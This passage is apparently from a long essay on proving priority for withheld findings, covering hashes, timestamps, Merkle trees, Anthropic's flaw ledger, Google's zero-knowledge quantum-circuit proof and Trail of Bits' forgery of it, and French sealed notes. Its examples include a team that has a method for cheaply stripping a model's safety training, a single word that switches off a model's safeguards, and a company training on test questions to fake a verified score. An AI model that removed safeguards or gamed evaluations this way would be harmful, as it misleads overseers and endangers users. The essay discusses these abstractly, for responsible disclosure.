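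An attacker with a thousand cores would still need less than a day and a half. Bricman adds that an attacker could use a language model to rank the possible answers and try the likeliest first. Slow hashing therefore makes each guess take more computation, but it doesn't prevent guessing. A team under embargo doesn't want anybody to test guesses before it publishes, so it can use a secret salt and an ordinary fast hash.

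### From write-up to proof

The team in the opening example, which has found an inexpensive way to strip out safety training, could protect its claim as follows.

1. The team writes up the finding in enough detail for another specialist to reproduce it, and includes its code and test results.
2. It adds the names of everyone who deserves credit, the date on which it intends to publish, and a random salt of 32 bytes.
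3. It hashes the finished file and stores several copies.
4. It obtains a timestamp for the hash from somebody outside the team.
5. It tells the developers who can fix the problem, and waits.
6. On the planned date, or after a rival has published, it releases the file and the timestamp.
7. Readers hash the file themselves, compare the result with the dated hash, and judge what the file contains.

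The names have to be inside the file because a hash does not identify its owner. Otherwise, someone who copied the hash and posted it elsewhere could claim the document when the team released it. The names also protect junior members, since a student named in the file can later show that her professor counted her as an author from the start. The intended date lets outsiders check whether the team waited as long as planned.

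The team has to keep the exact file, because saving it again in a different program can change a few invisible characters, which changes the whole hash. If the team loses the salt, it can no longer open the commitment. Each author should probably keep a copy of both, so that none of them can stop the others from proving their claim. Checking is easier, and McKenzie gives a single command, available on most computers, that calculates a file's hash.

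### Who vouches for the date

A *timestamp* is evidence from a party other than the holder that a document or commitment existed by a given date. Haber and Stornetta (1991) began *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* with the simplest method, which is to send the document to a company that keeps a copy and records the date. The company could read the document, lose it, or falsely date one for a friend. Sending only the document's hash keeps its contents private. If the company returns a signed certificate containing the hash and the time, it does not need to store anything, but it can still lie about the date.

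Haber and Stornetta solved this by linking the certificates in a chain. Each one includes the previous customer's hash and time, and a further hash that ties it to the certificates before that. If the company sold a false certificate dated last March, the certificates it issued just after that date would have to refer to the false one, but other customers already hold those. Anyone who doubts a certificate can check it against the next customer's, then the one after that, for as long as they like. The company could cheat only by inventing a chain of customers longer than anyone would check.

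Their other scheme, which needs no company, uses the document's hash to pick witnesses from a list of users, effectively at random, and each witness signs and dates it. A forger would have to keep altering the document until the hash picked only accomplices. If one user in ten is dishonest and the hash picks ten witnesses, that would take about 10 billion attempts on average.

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) made the chain much easier to check by using a structure now called a Merkle tree. The service joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until only one hash, the root, is left. It publishes the root where many people will see it. Each customer keeps the few hashes needed to compute the root from her own document, only 20 for a tree of a million documents.

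Bayer and colleagues suggested printing the root in a newspaper, because libraries in many places keep copies and nobody could alter them all. A message on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1994) shows that the developers had been doing this for more than two years in the public notices of the Sunday *New York Times*. Their company, Surety, continued the practice, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) has 2018 photographs of Haber with that week's hash.

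OpenTimestamps, a service created by the programmer Peter Todd, uses the digital currency Bitcoin in place of the newspaper. Bitcoin's record of payments is a chain of hashes, and thousands of computers hold copies. Todd explains that the service can combine any number of timestamps into one Bitcoin transaction, so users pay nothing and do not have to trust a central authority. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* describes how he used it to timestamp all 750 million files in the archive. In a single tree of that size, about 30 hashes would connect each file to the root.

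For a dangerous finding, a service like this has an advantage over posting the hash in a widely read forum, as McKenzie recommends. If a well-known safety researcher posts a hash there, readers learn that she has found something. In September 2026 a rumour about two mathematicians was enough to set thousands of AI agents to work on their problem. A hash inside a tree with many others reveals neither her name nor her subject, and she can keep the proof of its date private until she needs it.

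A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain date, but the document may be much older. Haber and Stornetta say a timestamp should usually count only as evidence against back-dating. That is enough for a priority claim. A holder may also want to show that a commitment is recent, for instance if people suspect her company of knowing about a flaw for a year before warning anyone. She can include in the file a number that nobody could have predicted, such as one an outsider supplied that day. This shows that the file was completed no earlier than that day, though she may still have known about the flaw before then.

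Hash functions can also fail with age. Researchers eventually produced a collision for SHA-1, once a standard function, by making two different PDF files with the same hash. Cryptographers had expected this for years, so careful holders would have had time to act. Bayer and colleagues show that a holder can renew an old timestamp if, before the old function fails, she uses a stronger function to have the document and its original certificate timestamped together. The document must be included because otherwise anyone who can create collisions could attach the old certificate to a different document. Haber and Stornetta's earlier suggestion of renewing only the certificate does not prevent this.

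Few embargoes will last long enough for this to matter, but it could matter for a method so dangerous that its discoverers keep it secret for decades.

### Opening only part of a document

A holder may want to reveal some of a document and keep the rest closed. She might need to show a prospective employer that she found a flaw in a certain model, without handing over the method. A Merkle tree makes this possible. Suppose she divides the file into four parts, containing the authors and the main claim, the models affected, the method, and the code. She adds a separate salt to each part and hashes it, which gives h1, h2, h3 and h4. She then timestamps only the root,

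R = H(H(h1 ‖ h2) ‖ H(h3 ‖ h4))

To open the first part, she releases it with its salt, h2 and the combined hash H(h3 ‖ h4). The employer can calculate R from these and see that the claim belongs to the dated document. Each part needs its own salt because the employer can now see h2, and without a salt could find the list of affected models by hashing guesses until one matched.

This also helps when a rival publishes a less dangerous version of the holder's result. The holder can open the parts the rival already made public, claim independent discovery, and leave the rest closed. With a single hash, she would have to choose between proving her claim and keeping the dangerous details secret.

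Philippe and colleagues designed a much larger tree for nuclear disarmament talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the start, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used for targeting if the talks failed. Under the proposal, North Korea would lay a grid of 151,200 points about a mile apart over its territory, and commit at each point to either the details of a site or a statement that nothing is there. It would hand over only the root of the tree at first, then reveal the sites one by one as negotiations and inspections progressed.

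If American officials suspected an undeclared site, they could give its coordinates and ask North Korea to show whether it had declared that point. If it had not, inspectors would have to visit it. Leaving a site out would therefore be risky for North Korea.

Each commitment in the tree includes a random number. Without it, all the empty points could have the same recognisable hash, and the one or two hundred that differed would reveal where the sites were. The tree cannot guarantee that the declaration is true, so the plan needs inspectors. Similarly, if a researcher reveals only her main claim, readers cannot check whether the hidden method supports it. Zero-knowledge proofs may help with some claims of this kind.

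### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

The largest public use of commitments for withheld AI findings is probably Anthropic's. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company's model had found thousands of serious software flaws. More than 99 percent of them were still unfixed, so the company could not describe them in public, and readers had to take most of the claim on trust. To hold themselves accountable, Carlini and colleagues published hashes of some of the details, including one for a flaw in unnamed software that runs virtual machines. They promised to release the document behind each hash within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

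Anthropic has since turned this into a public ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash comes from a structured record of one finding. The record includes the software project, the flaw's type and location, a description, steps to reproduce it, severity assessments by the model and any outside reviewers, and the hash of a file that demonstrates the flaw. The company hashes the record with SHA-3-512, a newer function than SHA-512.

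A new ledger entry shows only the hash and a date. After Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainers, it adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. It adds the project's name and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic normally publishes the full record then, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the original entry. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets a default period of 90 days, or less if a fix comes sooner. The company generally waits 45 days after a fix before publishing the full technical details.

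By 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries. According to Anthropic (2026), it had by then privately reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects. Maintainers had fixed 629 of them, or about one in eight. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the model's findings and confirmed 94.2 percent as real. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without that independent check, and it warns that these may include false alarms.

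The rules for changing entries are stricter than a company seeking only publicity would need. Anthropic says it never removes a hash. If it withdraws a finding, the entry stays in the ledger with a mark, and if it edits the details, it has to add a new entry with a new hash. When an outside firm revises a severity rating, readers can see both the new rating and the original. In the November update, three headline totals fell because Anthropic had found that many of its reports duplicated one another. Outsiders could see this correction, which a company might prefer to make quietly.

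These rules still allow Anthropic to withdraw a published report and take down the underlying record, leaving only the hash and some identifiers. Readers who did not save a copy can then no longer check it.

The list of what each record contains does not mention a salt. In most cases this probably does no harm, because nobody could guess the exact wording of a technical description. Each record also contains an identifier with an eight-character code, which stays secret until the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic chooses these codes at random, they partly serve as a salt. But the company leaves a field empty when it lacks the information, and a record with many empty fields would be easier to guess. Adding a random salt would protect even those records from guessing.

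The dates are a bigger weakness. Anthropic states that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash or first listed it. These dates therefore could not settle a dispute with someone who had reported the same flaw in the same week. An outsider who had saved a copy of the ledger could show which hashes it contained that day. Anthropic could provide better evidence by timestamping the whole ledger with a service such as OpenTimestamps after every update.

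Anthropic says the ledger is meant for accountability, and it serves that purpose fairly well even with unreliable dates. Outsiders can check whether the company had the findings it later describes, and count how many it has not yet revealed. A researcher claiming priority needs a reliable date much more than Anthropic does.

### What a commitment leaves unproved

A commitment doesn't show that a result is correct. Galileo's anagram was good evidence that he believed Saturn to be three bodies in August 1610, but he was wrong. Huygens later explained that a thin, flat ring surrounds the planet, after also announcing his discovery in an anagram. Readers of an opened commitment still have to check the work, as they would with a new paper.

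A commitment also doesn't show that its holder had finished the work. Biagioli considers what would have happened if Galileo had sent out his Venus anagram before completing his observations, and a competitor had then announced the phases of Venus. Galileo could have unscrambled the letters and claimed a discovery he had not quite made. A modern researcher could likewise commit to a promising idea, wait for someone else to make it work, and then reveal the file. Readers should therefore compare what is in the file with what the rival published, and give little credit for a hunch.

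A timestamp also cannot show where a document came from. A reviewer of a confidential manuscript could put his own name on a copy and timestamp it before the real authors do. Authors can guard against this by making a commitment before they show the work to anyone.

The most awkward problem is that people can make many commitments and open only one. Someone who wants to appear to have predicted the answers to ten yes-or-no questions can timestamp all 1,024 possible sets of answers for free, then open the one that turned out to be right. She could also put all 1,024 in one hash tree and timestamp only the root. Services such as OpenTimestamps combine strangers' hashes in the same way, so readers might not be able to tell that the other documents in the tree were hers.

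A commitment is almost worthless as evidence for a short prediction, or for a bare claim that some conjecture is true, because the holder could have committed to many guesses and opened only the correct one. It is much stronger evidence for a detailed method that works. Writing out a thousand attacks on a language model in the hope that one will later prove effective would itself take a great deal of research, so a holder who opens a file containing working code and test results almost certainly had the finding when they made the commitment.

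A public ledger reduces the problem for shorter claims. If a researcher lists every commitment under her own name and never deletes any, readers can see that she opened one out of 1,024. Anthropic's rule against removing withdrawn hashes has this effect. She could still keep a second list under another name, so the ledger works best for people and companies who would lose a lot if caught. The ledger also shows everyone that she is withholding something, which a private timestamp avoids.

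### Would other researchers give credit for a hash?

McKenzie argues that posting hashes repairs a faulty incentive. In his example, a researcher discovers a way to break into Google. Publishing it could help a criminal, so she tells Google privately. That is bad for her career, because such a discovery could bring job offers and consulting work, but after Google announces the fix she may have no credible way to show that she knew about the flaw first. If she posts a hash of her write-up before contacting Google and publishes the write-up after the fix, everyone who matters to her professionally will accept that she had the document when she posted the hash.

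This is convincing for computer security, where people have long recognised the practice. But in McKenzie's example no other researcher publishes the discovery, and the researcher only has to prove to her own profession that she knew about a flaw before its owner announced it. A holder who has been scooped is asking for something more difficult, because she wants people to give her part of the credit that would normally go to whoever published first.

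The dispute over Neptune's discovery shows how firmly scientists can refuse to credit a secret finding. In the 1840s John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France independently calculated where an unknown planet should be. Le Verrier published his result, while Adams only told several people, including the Astronomer Royal. Biagioli quotes the French physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who accepted that Adams had made the calculation first but wrote that the discovery "belongs to him, who proclaimed and published it to all". Biot thought a secret discovery did not count, even though Adams had living witnesses who knew what he had found. Biot never doubted these witnesses, who were better evidence than a hash.

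The Scottish physicist David Brewster disagreed. He argued that under patent law, telling more than one person about an invention amounted to publishing it, so Adams's discovery had been public all along. A commitment would fail Brewster's test, because it reveals nothing about the finding until the holder opens it.

Structural biology provides better evidence, because the dated deposits in Hill and Stein's study worked much like timestamped commitments. The deposits may have prevented a larger loss, but the losing papers still received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning ones, so other scientists did not treat the two equally.

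If commitments protected AI researchers' credit as well as those deposits protected biologists' credit, they would help, but much less than McKenzie's argument suggests. In the earlier worked example, a frightened holder with that much protection would wait about three months, compared with 17 months if her credit were completely safe.

Custom may also limit how long a holder can wait before opening her commitment. Biagioli notes that seventeenth-century scholars expected an author to explain an anagram reasonably soon, and that an author who took too long effectively gave up priority. This was reasonable, because otherwise someone could have claimed a discovery forever without letting anybody use it. But if the same custom applied to dangerous findings, the people who waited longest would lose priority. A holder could safely rely on a dated commitment only if those who judge AI research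 had already agreed that it counts, and for how long.

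## Proving a result without publishing it

A hash on its own gives other researchers little reason to credit the person who made it, because they cannot tell whether the file contains a working method until she releases it. This can be a serious problem for her in a long embargo, since she may need the credit for a job application months before she plans to release the file.

She could give them evidence straight away with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. If the proof also covers her hash, readers know that the hidden file does what she claims, and they can check later that the file she reveals is the same one.

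### Checking a secret file with a public program

*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, gives a small example. A program adds two secret numbers. Someone who runs it on 2 and 3 can publish the total, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can verify the proof, but it doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

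The method becomes useful when the program tests something harder than whether two numbers add up to 5. The holder writes a program that checks whether a file does what she claims, runs it on her secret file, and publishes the program, the result and the proof. Readers can study the program to see what it tested without seeing the file.

This is possible because a program runs as a long series of simple steps, each of which determines the computer's next state. Software called a zero-knowledge virtual machine records those states in an enormous table and turns the rules connecting them into equations. A false entry would make the equations fail at nearly every point that could be tested, so a few random tests are enough to expose it. The software packs the results into a short proof that hides the table. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the program, but checking it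 is quick.

### Google's withheld circuits

The fullest test of this method so far involved quantum computing rather than AI. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of web traffic and the signatures that authorise Bitcoin and Ethereum payments. A large enough quantum computer could break it using Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built such a machine, so researchers publish estimates of how large it would have to be, which others use to judge how soon they must replace the cryptography.

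In 2025, Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google Quantum AI, found a way to reduce the resources needed for quantum attacks on cryptography about tenfold. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, writes that he had published similar improvements before and meant to publish this one, but met resistance because some companies might not replace their cryptography in time, and the details could then help attackers more than defenders. He and his colleagues compromised by publishing proofs that the improved circuits existed, without publishing the circuits.

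Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced the result at the end of March 2026 in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of quantum memory, could break a key in about nine minutes. Earlier estimates of the qubits needed were nearly 20 times as high. They wrote that previous work on zero-knowledge disclosure had used flaws that were already public, while they used it to disclose a new attack.

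Their proof covered the most expensive part of the attack, a calculation called point addition. A circuit for this is a list of operations on *logical qubits*, which are error-corrected qubits that each consist of hundreds of physical ones. The smaller of the team's two circuits used at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the costly operations that largely determine how long an attack takes. A full attack needs 28 point additions, each with some extra work to look up values in a table, so the total is

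28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2^16) ≈ 81 million

Toffoli gates, within the 90 million that the team announced for the whole attack.

The checking program first published a hash of the secret circuit. It then simulated the circuit on 9,024 test inputs, stopping with an error if any answer was wrong, and confirmed that the numbers of qubits and gates were within the stated limits.

If the team had chosen the test inputs, it could have picked ones that a faulty circuit happened to get right. The program therefore generated them from the circuit's own bytes, so that any change to the circuit produced a different test. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs would pass with a probability of at most

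(1 − 0.01)^9024 ≈ 2^−130

which is negligible. Shor's algorithm can tolerate a few errors, so the circuit did not have to be perfect.

*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, points out that the proof did not cover the rest of the attack or the hardware assumptions behind the figure of 500,000 physical qubits. The paper accompanying the proof also did not fully explain how errors in one point addition would add up over 28. If each addition were right only 99 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all 28 would succeed in about 75 percent of attempts. An attacker would sometimes have to try again, which hardly weakens the warning.

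### The forged proof

About two weeks after the announcement, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits exploited mistakes he had found in Google's verification software to produce a proof that the software accepted. The proof appeared to beat Google's on every measure, claiming 1,164 qubits, half as many total operations and no Toffoli gates, but Ryan had made no advance in quantum computing.

The program failed to check whether each operation in the secret file was of a valid type, so Ryan could use invalid types to make the simulator carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also failed to check that an operation's inputs and output were different qubits. This let him erase a qubit in a way that a real quantum circuit cannot, which made the calculation much easier to design. His circuit actually used almost 6 million Toffoli gates and would not have worked on a quantum computer.

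Google corrected the program, and Babbush and colleagues issued a revised paper in mid-April with new proofs for the same circuits. Their scientific claims still held, but for two weeks nobody could have told a genuine proof from a forged one by checking it.

Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and the people who build proof systems. A researcher claiming priority this way needs readers to trust her checking program, and few people who judge AI research could audit one. Ryan found the mistakes only because Google had published its simulator with thorough instructions. A dishonest researcher who found similar mistakes could have kept them secret and claimed a discovery. People would eventually question her hash, but she could refuse to reveal what she had hashed by claiming the finding was too dangerous ever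 to release.

The corrected version also had different hashes, although the circuits were the same, because the team had switched from hashing the program's internal copy of each circuit to hashing the circuit file itself. Readers can still check the old hashes with the first version of the software. A holder who expects to rely on a hash in a priority dispute should settle such details before publishing, because an unexplained change would look suspicious.

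People can also exploit a test that contains no mistakes. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest to design better circuits, which uses the same kind of test. Contestants can add pairs of operations that cancel out. The circuit behaves the same, but its bytes change, so the program generates new test inputs. Someone with a slightly faulty circuit can repeat this until it passes. The contest allows 2^48 variations, enough to hide an error rate of nearly 0.4 percent, but hiding 1 percent would take more than 2^128 attempts. Google's claim of 99 percent accuracy is therefore safe from this trick, though a claim of 99.9 percent would not be.

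The proof may also become less reliable as evidence over time. Babbush and colleagues note that its final step relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer of the kind they warn about could forge it. Timestamping such a proof now would help keep it usable as evidence in 20 years.

### Reproduced in 63 days

On 1 June 2026, 63 days after the paper appeared, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits that performed about as well as Google's. His circuits, described in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher 2026), used about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's and between 6.5 and 10 percent fewer Toffoli gates. He released his code and explained the design in full, as is usual in the field, and declined to discuss Google's arguments for secrecy.

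Schrottenloher took the central idea for his circuit from an earlier paper by Google researchers on a different problem. Point addition requires a division, which circuits usually carry out with a version of Euclid's method for finding common factors. Older designs had to track four changing numbers at once. Schrottenloher's circuit tracks only two, records each choice it makes, and replays the record afterwards to reconstruct the others, which saves a lot of memory. The Google team did not expect the secret to last the year. Gidney writes that the team had published the multiplication technique four months before announcing its proofs, and knew that a reader could "put two and two together".

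Some specialists had guessed the general approach much sooner. By 2 April, a participant in the cryptography mailing list discussion *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026) had written that the figures were not so surprising and probably came from optimisations similar to some already described.

The contest that Long and colleagues describe began in late May, and Gidney calls it a direct consequence of Google's paper. More than 100 people took part, many using AI agents to propose and test changes. A circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates, and lower was better. By 26 July, the best score was less than half of Google's.

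| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | What its designers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | Proof only |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | Proof only |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 claimed, 6.0 million in fact | Proof and code |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Full design |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Full design |
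| Contest, best by 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 million | Full design |

The contest task was slightly easier, because the circuit received one of the two points as ordinary data. When Long and colleagues adapted the winning design to a full attack, it needed 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates, still fewer of both than Google's smallest circuit. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both the contest paper and Google's paper.

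### Gidney's objections

On the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared, Gidney congratulated him and gave three reasons not to use the method again.

He argued first that announcing a secret draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thought wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred. The contest is evidence for this, although some of the interest surely came from the prospect of stealing bitcoins in nine minutes. Publishing the circuits would have attracted rivals too, and they could have started from Google's design. His objection therefore applies mainly to someone who could have kept the result secret and said nothing about it.

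Gidney's second objection is that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. He gives the example of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. People had the same worry about the transistor, and knowing that a solution existed helped an AI model persist with the AES cipher. Google's proof was an even better hint than the garbled rumour about the Navier–Stokes equations that reached OpenAI, because it gave rivals exact figures to aim for. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the proof also revealed two features of their method, though they thought neither would surprise an expert. Someone with an unpublished result could reveal less by proving a weaker claim than the result supports, but would get less credit.

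The third objection is that the proof tells criminals and governments whom to threaten for the secret. Gidney writes that if powerful quantum computers already existed, it would be "idiotic" for someone to announce that only they knew how to carry out attacks with far fewer resources. This danger is more immediate for many AI findings, because an attacker who learned how to remove a model's safeguards could do it the same day. The holder could publish the proof anonymously and include her name in the hashed file, but then she could not use it in this winter's job application.

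Gidney thought the benefits of secrecy were negligible and concluded, "We should just publish openly." For these circuits he was probably right. No attacker could have used them during the 63 days, because the necessary computer didn't exist. The secret had to last for years to do much good, since Google does not plan to finish replacing its vulnerable cryptography until 2029. The secret was also unusually weak, because the team had already published the main idea.

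A two-month delay would help much more with a flaw that attackers could use immediately and developers could fix in six weeks. The holder would usually do better to warn the developers privately, but a proof might make sense if she had to persuade many organisations to act and they would not take her word. She should set a date for releasing the details; Google did not set one. Trail of Bits similarly says that a proof can show how urgent a fix is but cannot replace eventual disclosure.

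### What the proof achieved

Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, reported that Google had consulted the US government and urged other researchers to use its method of proof. They argued that an unsupported estimate could itself harm cryptocurrencies, whose value depends partly on public confidence. The proof let them warn people without relying on trust alone.

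At least some defenders acted on the proof. Before anybody had reproduced the circuits, Symbolic Software advised all its clients to design new systems that could withstand quantum computers. Acting too early would waste some engineering work, but acting too late could let attackers steal keys and data that nobody could get back. The firm still called the evidence "a strong signal that is not yet conclusive". It worried that less reputable organisations would use the same method, and that outsiders could only verify a claim the prover had chosen, without being able to improve the circuit or find errors in the wider argument. A proof also doesn't show that secrecy was justified, so a company could use one to advertise a result it was hiding for commercial reasons.

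The team also kept its priority. In the abstract, Schrottenloher credits Babbush and colleagues with reducing the cost by a factor of two to three, and Long and colleagues use Google's figures as the benchmark they try to improve on. These researchers gave full credit for circuits they had never seen, far better treatment than Adams received over Neptune.

An unknown researcher could not count on the same response. Google's team had published leading work on such attacks for years, so many readers would have believed its figures without a proof. A researcher without that reputation would need the proof more, but would also find it harder to pay for the computing and to get experts to examine her checking program. Even Google lost some of the credit for explaining the method. Long and colleagues trace their designs to the earlier Google paper and to Schrottenloher because they could read and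 build on those works. Trail of Bits observes that the most cited papers tend to be those that help other researchers reproduce the work.

### Which AI findings could a holder prove?

The method suits findings that a program can check, provided the holder can publish the program without giving away the secret. Google's circuits were ideal because an ordinary computer could simulate them and the correct results of point addition were already known.

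Mathematical results found with AI are a promising case. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a computer-checked proof about the Euler equations in late August 2026 and wanted several more weeks to make it readable. In principle, they could have run the proof checker inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine and published evidence that they had a valid proof. That would have protected their claim while they rewrote the proof. But it would also have confirmed the rumour that OpenAI heard, and OpenAI's agents needed only 88 hours.

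The method could also support claims about software flaws. The secret would be an input that makes the software misbehave, and the checking program would run the software on that input. Anthropic could in theory attach such a proof to each hash in its ledger, so readers would not have to take unreviewed findings on trust. But the proof would have to identify the software, which the ledger conceals until the disclosure period ends, so attackers would know where to look.

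Proving a model's score on a fixed test is harder but possible. The company would publish a hash of the model, run it on the test questions inside the proof system, and prove the score without releasing the model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, names work by South and colleagues as the foundation for such verifiable evaluations. It reports that researchers have demonstrated proofs for small models, but that proving a leading model's output would take far too much time and computing to be commercially practical. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), Sun and colleagues' zkLLM was the first system to prove the output of a language model with 13 billion parameters. A model of that size is more than eight times as large as GPT-2, but probably much smaller than today's leading models.

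Such a proof would show only that the model got the score. A company could train a model on the test questions and then give a valid proof of its high score, much as Ryan satisfied Google's program without solving its problem. Using the model's hash to choose questions from a large pool would make this harder, unless the company could try thousands of slightly different models until it drew an easy set.

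The team in the opening example wants to prove that it can cheaply remove a model's safety training. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, the team could keep its altered version secret and prove how many of 100 harmful requests that version answers. The checking program would have to judge the answers, probably with a second model, which adds to the cost and gives a dishonest team another way to cheat. Readers would learn only that the team had an altered model that complied. The finding is important because the method is cheap and works on other models, and the proof would not show either.

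To prove more, the team would have to prove how it trained the model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes systems that prove somebody produced a model by applying a declared training procedure to a particular dataset, while keeping the data and the model private. But here the procedure is the secret. The team could hide it by treating the training code as another private input, as Google did with its circuit, but it would then have to prove every step of the training, which would take a great deal of computation for any but small models.

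General insights are even harder to prove without publishing them. Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain order of training examples makes models learn faster. She could prove that one small model reached a certain score after a certain amount of training, but the discovery's value depends on whether it works for other models and datasets, including ones that nobody has built yet. No fixed program can check that. Other researchers normally find out by trying the method themselves, so they need to know what it is.

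A salt stops rivals from testing guesses against a hash, but it doesn't protect a very short secret that they can test another way. If the secret is one word that switches off a downloadable model's safeguards, anyone who sees the proof can test guesses on the model itself, so announcing that the word exists would soon lead others to find it.

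## Private registries that record a finding and open it later

Some findings are too general to prove with a program, and others are so easy to guess that even announcing them is risky. A researcher could instead give such a finding to a *private registry*, a third party that records the date and keeps the content closed until an agreed time. With a hash, she has to look after the document herself, and nobody can use the hash if she loses the file or dies. A registry keeps a copy, which its staff can read if the rules allow, but she has to trust the people who run it.

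A registry's rules have to cover what the depositor hands over, what dated receipt she gets, who may read the deposit and when it opens. They should also cover what happens when two people deposit the same finding.

### The sealed notes in Paris

The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed notes, or *plis cachetés*, since 1735. It had received more than 18,000 by 2012, according to a 2013 article in Pour la Science by two scientists who have headed the commission that opens them.

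Under the Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), a sealed note establishes the date of a discovery without publication. The depositor writes her name on the envelope but need not give a title. The Academy records the date and a number on the envelope, in a register and on her receipt. She can take the envelope back unopened at any time, but must wait two years before asking the commission to open it. After 100 years the Academy may open it without asking anybody.

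The two-year wait would be a serious problem for a team planning a six-month embargo. If the team were scooped in the second month, it could not have its note opened for another 22 months. When several people deposit a note together, all of them have to sign the request to open it, so a professor and her student could each block the other.

Each author may deposit only two notes a year. With free timestamps, someone could easily commit to all 1,024 sets of yes-or-no answers and reveal only the right one, but depositing each set as a separate note would take 512 years. If she put them all in one envelope, the commission would see the wrong ones when it opened the envelope.

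Depositors have asked the Academy to open or return only a small fraction of the notes. Pour la Science suggests that a note mattered to its author only if somebody else claimed the discovery before the author published it. Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville, who invented a machine for transcribing sound, was one author who needed his notes. He deposited two in 1857, while his research was incomplete. In 1860 he realised that other scientists were working in the field, had the notes opened and published them, according to The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*.

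Louis Pasteur used a note less successfully in 1869. He read an Austrian team's paper on a silkworm disease, hurriedly wrote a reply and deposited it six days later to avoid any dispute over priority. Because he wrote the note after the Austrians had published, it could not show that he was first, and he never asked for it to be opened.

A few depositors had reasons closer to those for withholding a dangerous AI finding. In 1885 Étienne-Jules Marey, a pioneer of high-speed photography, deposited techniques for training soldiers to shoot at moving targets because he wanted only the French army to benefit. A footnote in *On the exchanges between W. Doeblin and B. Hostinský* mentions that scientists silenced for racial or political reasons also used the notes during the German occupation.

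The Academy does not check a sealed note when it arrives. The physicist René Blondlot used sealed notes to protect four of the 14 short papers he published in 1903 and 1904 on N rays, a supposed new form of radiation that does not exist.

### Wolfgang Doeblin's exercise book

The best-known sealed note came from Wolfgang Doeblin, a German-born mathematician serving in the French army. In February 1940 he sent the Academy his work on Kolmogorov's equation, which describes how likely a randomly moving particle is to be in a given place at a given time. He took his own life that June, aged 25, as German troops reached the village where he was.

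Doeblin wanted to describe the particle's path as well as the probabilities. Ordinary calculus does not work on such a path because it is too jagged. When x changes by a small amount dx, a function f(x) normally changes by about f′(x)dx, and the terms involving (dx)² are small enough to ignore. Along the standard random path B, called Brownian motion, the squared steps add up to the time that has passed. An extra term therefore remains:

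f(B(t)) = f(B(0)) + ∫ f′(B) dB + ½ ∫ f″(B) ds

with both integrals running from time 0 to t. If f(x) is x² and the path starts at zero, the last term is t, which ordinary calculus would leave out. Mathematicians call this Itô's formula, after Kiyosi Itô, who began publishing on the subject in 1944 and proved the formula in a 1951 paper. The University of St Andrews' *Wolfgang Doeblin* confirms that the sealed note contained a version of it.

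Nobody working on the subject knew this. Kahane (2006) recalls in *L'affaire Doeblin* that the historian Bernard Bru learned of the note in 1991 from a letter in another mathematician's papers. The Academy needed the family's permission to open it before 2040, and the first attempts to persuade Doeblin's brother failed. In May 2000 the commission opened the envelope and found a school exercise book full of crossings-out. Bru had to reconstruct the text before the Academy's journal could publish it that December.

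As promised, the registry kept the document safe for 60 years, and the document's date showed that Doeblin had anticipated Itô. But by then mathematicians had built the theory without him. Jarrow and Protter (2004) write in *A short history of stochastic integration and mathematical finance* that he had given a modern treatment of these random processes decades before anyone else. Lecture notes from UCLA acknowledge his independent discovery but still call the result the Itô formula.

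Mathematicians could build on the work Doeblin published. Much of Joseph Doob's influential 1953 book on random processes rests on the 13 papers and 13 short notes he produced in about five years. Few people took up one of his best published ideas until the early 1970s, but other mathematicians could at least find it. A holder who deposits a result for six months risks much less than Doeblin lost, even in a field that moves quickly.

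### Public-key cryptography inside GCHQ

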